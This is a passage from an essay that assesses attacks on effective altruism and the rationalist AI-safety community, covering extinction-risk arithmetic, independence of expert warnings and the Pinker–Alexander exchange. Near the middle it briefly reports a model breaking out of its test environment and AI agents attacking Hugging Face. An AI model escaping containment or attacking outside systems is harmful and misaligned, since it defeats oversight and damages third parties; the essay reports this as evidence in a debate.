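But the leading advocates do not say that the danger is tiny. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* reports that Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10%, which Geoffrey Hinton found not unreasonable, and that Scott Alexander's is 20%. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These people have also spent years describing the causal chain that DataRepublican says they don't need. Critics may find the chain unconvincing and the numbers much too high, but that differs from claiming that any number above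 zero would be enough for the advocates' argument.

The case for precaution does not need future generations either. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, the expected gain is

8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million lives.

The policy would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing eight billion deaths. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have a strong reason to act, because the policy would save 3.4 million of 340 million Americans in expectation.

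If only people alive today count, the size of the probability matters a great deal. A policy that reduced the risk by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives, and one that reduced it by one in a hundred million would save 80. A malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 could save 80 people for $400,000, so someone who counts only living people should prefer it to any AI project that costs more and saves no more people. Bostrom's figures make the same one-in-a-hundred-million reduction worth a hundred million lives. DataRepublican's criticism therefore fits a longtermist who multiplies tiny probabilities by an enormous future, but not someone who thinks the danger is 10% and cares about people alive today.

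A high estimate of the danger does not fully answer her, though. A donor might think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and also think that their own gift changes it by one part in a hundred million. The decision to give depends on the size of that change. A treaty between the largest AI powers might change the risk by whole percentage points, so the objection is weaker against government policy than against individual donations.

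DataRepublican's more basic objection is that nobody can meaningfully calculate the value of the future. Venkatesh Rao, a writer who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, makes a similar point more carefully. Rao (2026) argues in *EA Safety* that the movement is good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. It is easier to move an estimate from 80% to 60% than to admit that people in another discipline or moral tradition may see something the calculation cannot include. In the example above, the one percentage point is only an assumption, even though the eight billion people are real.

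Rough numbers, however, are a poor reason for confidence in either direction. Anyone who says the risk is too small to bother with has also made an estimate. DataRepublican herself describes virus research with a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1% chance of killing 10 million people. She thinks many conservatives would refuse it. Refusing means giving a small chance of disaster more weight than a likely benefit, which is sensible if the 1% is about right. The disagreement about AI is mostly over whether the chance of disaster is anywhere near that high.

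She also points out that would-be tyrants have always predicted catastrophes, and says these have "never materialized". The failed predictions of mass starvation are a reason to be sceptical of the next alarm. But nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Disagreements inside the communities

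People in these communities who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more powerful AI. Joe Carlsmith thinks AI could well destroy humanity's future, but he works for Anthropic, an AI developer. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percents, but calls the people trying to pause AI "bad people". Shapira, who interviewed him in *Michael Vassar (Ex-President of the Singularity Institute) Says Rationalists Are DOOMING*, argued that the public needs to quickly become more frightened.

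Others doubt the danger itself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend their company, Mechanize, against people who say its work will destroy the world. They complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", which makes it hard to know what to answer. Someone who liked the essay later reposted it on the EA Forum. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand that only empirical evidence should count. The exchange shows that members can promote a direct attack on the case for AI danger, but one post is not enough to tell how common such doubts are.

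Some of the disagreement is old. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* answers Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had written favourably about effective altruism but left one of the movement's conferences worried about its treatment of AI. The reply praises his earlier articles but says that factual errors and poor background research weakened this one. Other disputes are newer and concern technical questions. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* links to a debate hosted by FAR.AI, in which Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka discuss whether today's safety techniques are enough.

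The movement's other causes are another reason not to treat it as a single bloc on AI. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) reports that Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, counts global poverty and farmed animals among its three main causes. Zachary Robinson is therefore fair in denying that EA is AI safety. But he concedes that AI gets the most emphasis, so critics who discuss AI first are not misrepresenting the movement's current priorities.

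Singer overstates this defence. In the Spanish version of his column, he writes that 61% of about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey would direct the movement's resources to present suffering, while only 35% leaned towards long-term causes. He treats these figures as percentages of respondents, but they are the average shares of resources that respondents would give to each group of causes. A typical respondent could have divided the resources among all the causes, and around 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority.

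Critics also dispute the claim that AI is just one cause among many. Techdirt cites William MacAskill's remarks from 2012 that newcomers often came to accept the arguments about existential risk. If so, some of the movement's variety at any moment may come from members who have not yet accepted those arguments but later will. The survey is some evidence against this, because the most engaged members still gave nearly 30% of resources to people in the near term.

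Rao thinks arguments about membership miss the point. He cares about who has learned a recognisable set of ideas and methods and acts on them, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. He calls this larger group the "EA formation", and it extends from philanthropy to parts of the AI industry. The concept is useful for studying influence, because it explains how people with opposite policies can make the same mistake, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will do. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes these communities as "ubiquitous" both among the people developing AI and among those sounding the alarm. Knowing only that someone belongs to them is therefore not enough to tell whether that person wants to build AI or ban it.

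### Shrimp, lions and cults

Many attacks on effective altruism list its strangest conclusions. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a "secular cult". Its examples include a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering, and a more recent claim that insects matter more in total than people do. The Dossier also cites Singer's view that newborn babies do not have the same claim to life as self-aware people.

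Some critics find the ideas absurd but refuse to draw a conclusion about AI from that. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* coins the abbreviation ERL for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, and describes their popular versions as a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. The writer says that the number of AI "doomers" from that world "gives me a lot of pause", but adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". DataRepublican also asks her readers to set the shrimp aside before she makes her main argument.

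The Economist gives a better reason to care about the odd conclusions. If an argument leads to an intolerable conclusion, one of its steps must be wrong, even if nobody can find which one. This is a sound way to test a method, but a faulty step undermines only the arguments that use it.

The case for helping shrimp assumes that shrimp can suffer, that their suffering matters morally, and that it adds up across enormous numbers of them. The case for AI danger assumes that machines may become more capable than people, that their goals may differ from what people want, and that nobody may be able to correct them in time. Someone who cares nothing about shrimp can still accept all three claims about AI. The two cases do share a step if the one about AI relies on adding up trillions of future lives. The Economist's test counts against that version, but not against the calculation for the eight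 billion people alive now.

Effective altruists cannot escape the criticism just by choosing a milder definition of their movement. MacAskill told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that people sometimes confuse its uncontroversial basic ideas with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Hardly anyone objects to asking how to do the most good. MacAskill himself says the real disagreements are about what follows from that question, and critics are entitled to start there. But they cannot fairly hold every oddity against every member. The New Republic sees the movement as moral cover for the very rich, but says that this is "in no way true of everyone" in it.

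The harshest article about the rationalists, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), comes closest to a pure dismissal. Gyges writes that everyone else in AI safety is "in effect, a smokescreen for this core group and their ideas". It has good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. For example, he and Elon Musk both attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and an EA conference that August, four months before Musk co-founded OpenAI.

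Scientists can be influenced by the movement without serving as cover for it. If every scientist who worries about AI counts as cover, no scientist could provide evidence against Gyges's theory. Stuart Russell published mathematics that anyone can check, and Bengio chose a remedy that Yudkowsky had criticised. Gyges would have to explain what else either man could have done to count as independent.

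Gyges also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, whose opinions show that the two questions are separate. Roon used the phrase "sex cult" too, and said that the members of Yudkowsky's circle do not realise how hard they have made it to take them seriously. He then called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and said he takes Yudkowsky's statements quite seriously. Torres, who calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult", also supports a moratorium on AI research.

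Whether a group behaves like a cult could still matter to an outsider who relies on its members' word. If members risk losing their friends or jobs by disagreeing, the outsider learns little more from hearing a hundred of them say the same thing than from hearing one. The charge is then a claim about how members form and express their opinions, and critics could support it with evidence of what happens to those who dissent.

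### When it matters where a warning came from

People who learned from the same teachers, depend on the same donors and socialize together may share the same mistakes. Greenwood describes safety researchers and company staff living in the same group houses around San Francisco, reading the same rationalist fiction and going to the same parties. She has only broad theories about how these connections shaped the industry, but her description gives outsiders reason to ask how many of these people formed their views independently.

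Suppose a listener thinks the odds that AI poses a serious danger are 1 to 100. Each of ten people then gives a warning that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. One warning doubles the odds. The combined effect of all ten depends on how the ten people reached their conclusions.

| How the ten came to give the warning | Odds multiplied by | Listener's final probability |
|---|---|---|
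| Each worked it out separately | 2^10 = 1,024 | 91% |
| They belong to three circles, and each circle repeats one person | 2^3 = 8 | 7% |
| All ten repeat the same person | 2 | 2% |
| All ten would have given it whatever the facts | 1 | 1% |

The difference between 91% and 2% is the strongest reason to investigate the origins of a warning, because a long list of signatures could justify near-certainty or almost no change of mind. But even in the bottom row, the listener's estimate stays where it started, at about 1%.

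DataRepublican places effective altruists in the bottom row. She asks whether they would be at peace if nobody had invented AI, and answers that they would be just as scared of something else. Yudkowsky's history gives this some support, since he feared nanotechnology before he feared AI. But several people changed their minds when they learned more. Karnofsky criticised the argument in 2012 and accepted it by 2016, and Hinton became alarmed after seeing what language models could do. Nadav Brandes, the genetics researcher, told AFP that he had found effective altruists' interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" and now thinks he was wrong. His change of mind is weaker evidence than Hinton's, because he may have followed people he already respected.

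The truth is probably somewhere in the middle of the table. Russell, Hinton and Bengio borrowed the argument, but they also checked it for mistakes and could have found one, so their agreement is partly independent.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists have asked dismayingly little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and have assumed that those who build AI must know best. Asking about origins is legitimate here, because when someone asks others to believe a claim on authority, that authority becomes part of the argument. If it turns out to be weak, the listener loses a reason to believe the claim and has to look for others.

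Test results and arguments need much less discounting than head-counts of experts. If a laboratory reports that a model broke out of its test environment, investigators can inspect the records or try to repeat the test. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had commercial reasons to wish they hadn't, so people can believe the attack happened without trusting a rationalist. Deciding what the attack implies about future systems still takes judgement, which the experts' shared assumptions can influence.

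Forecasts are also useful because anyone can compare them with events. The Economist credits effective altruists with repeated success in predicting AI's rapid progress, and says that many recent incidents resemble scenarios on their old blogs. A fair assessment would also count the misses, such as Yudkowsky's hope in 1999 of having a self-improving AI by 2010. Even a good record of predicting how fast AI will improve is only indirect evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

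The table applies equally to people who call the danger exaggerated. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have been trying to spread a more positive message about AI, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Both companies depend on demand for AI. If ten investors would all call the fear exaggerated to protect their shares, whether or not it was, their agreement should not change a listener's opinion. However, people's interests do not determine what they do. In an article listed by Shapira, the New York Times reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had backed out of giving a second $25 million to a political committee that supports the AI industry.

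Defenders of effective altruism can also misuse arguments about motives. Some critics of the administration told Forlini that its attack on the movement is a distraction from growing public concern about AI. They may be right, but the attack could still contain accurate criticism. Singer's English article also contrasts Trump's poor approval ratings with the majority support it reports for effective altruism among people familiar with the movement, but neither side's popularity shows whether its claims about AI are true.

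### Pinker, Alexander and personal attacks

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and instead wrote Alexander an open letter in the magazine Quillette. As IT之家 summarises it, Pinker thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated and that stories about paperclip-making machines are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admits that he underestimated both language models and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

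Pinker therefore rejects one prediction but accepts that AI needs safeguards. He differs from Alexander mainly on extinction and on how to slow or control AI development, since Alexander favours both an international agreement to slow it and better safety research.

Alexander answered with a letter in which he calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but he addresses the arguments first. Pinker had objected that "doomer" scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be better still. He cites a study in which one underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests from grammar to programming. He also mentions a spoof paper that purports to prove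 machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though nobody has trouble saying that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

This is a good reply to the claim that "more intelligent" has no useful meaning. Pinker makes a separate point that even a brilliant system needs observation and experiment to learn about the world. That need could limit how quickly such a system becomes dangerous. A single factor behind test scores also doesn't show what a system would do with its abilities.

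Alexander also reminds Pinker of doubts he expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how much language models would improve. This is about Pinker himself, but it isn't a fallacy, because a record of predictions helps readers decide how far to trust the next one. The remark about honour is different, because neither it nor Pinker's conduct affects the strength of Alexander's arguments.

Alexander himself gave better advice in a passage collected on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*. He tells readers who have lost respect for Pinker over AI to set aside the question of respect and treat him as a "black box" that produces ideas for them to evaluate. He says they should be glad of any good ideas they would not have thought of. Someone who dislikes LessWrong could read it in the same way.

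### Doubting the danger and objecting to who controls AI

Several of the strongest attacks on these communities are about power. Gyges's subtitle is "These people shouldn't make policy", and Greenwood's title is about who should regulate AI. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still agree with both. In its *Position Paper*, AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus, because highly capable models already need governing. It also distinguishes longtermism and effective altruism, as schools of thought, from the aims of considering the future and using evidence.

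Origins and ties are relevant to this kind of objection. If a researcher shares a house with someone whose company she is supposed to inspect, the public has reason to want another inspector, even if her last report was correct. The same would be true of an official who owned shares in the company. Asking for an inspector without such ties is not the genetic fallacy, because the question is whom to trust with a job.

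Readers may also think Yudkowsky is right about the danger of AI and still regard his remedy as reckless. In a 2023 essay in Time, which Gyges reproduces in part, he wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. Whether to adopt that policy depends partly on his estimate of the danger, but also on the chance that the threat would work and the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and he has no special authority on either of those.

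The Economist says effective altruists in Silicon Valley may come to believe that only they can be trusted with AI. They fear a machine that pursues one fatally wrong objective, and the magazine warns that a small group of people could do the same. Rao says the movement's aims are mostly good but wants checks on its growing power. Neither argument depends on AI being harmless, and both become more urgent if AI is as powerful as effective altruists expect.

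Elected legislatures, published evidence and inspectors with no stake in the companies would answer much of this objection, and would also limit what investors and presidents could decide alone. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which would leave the decision to one person.
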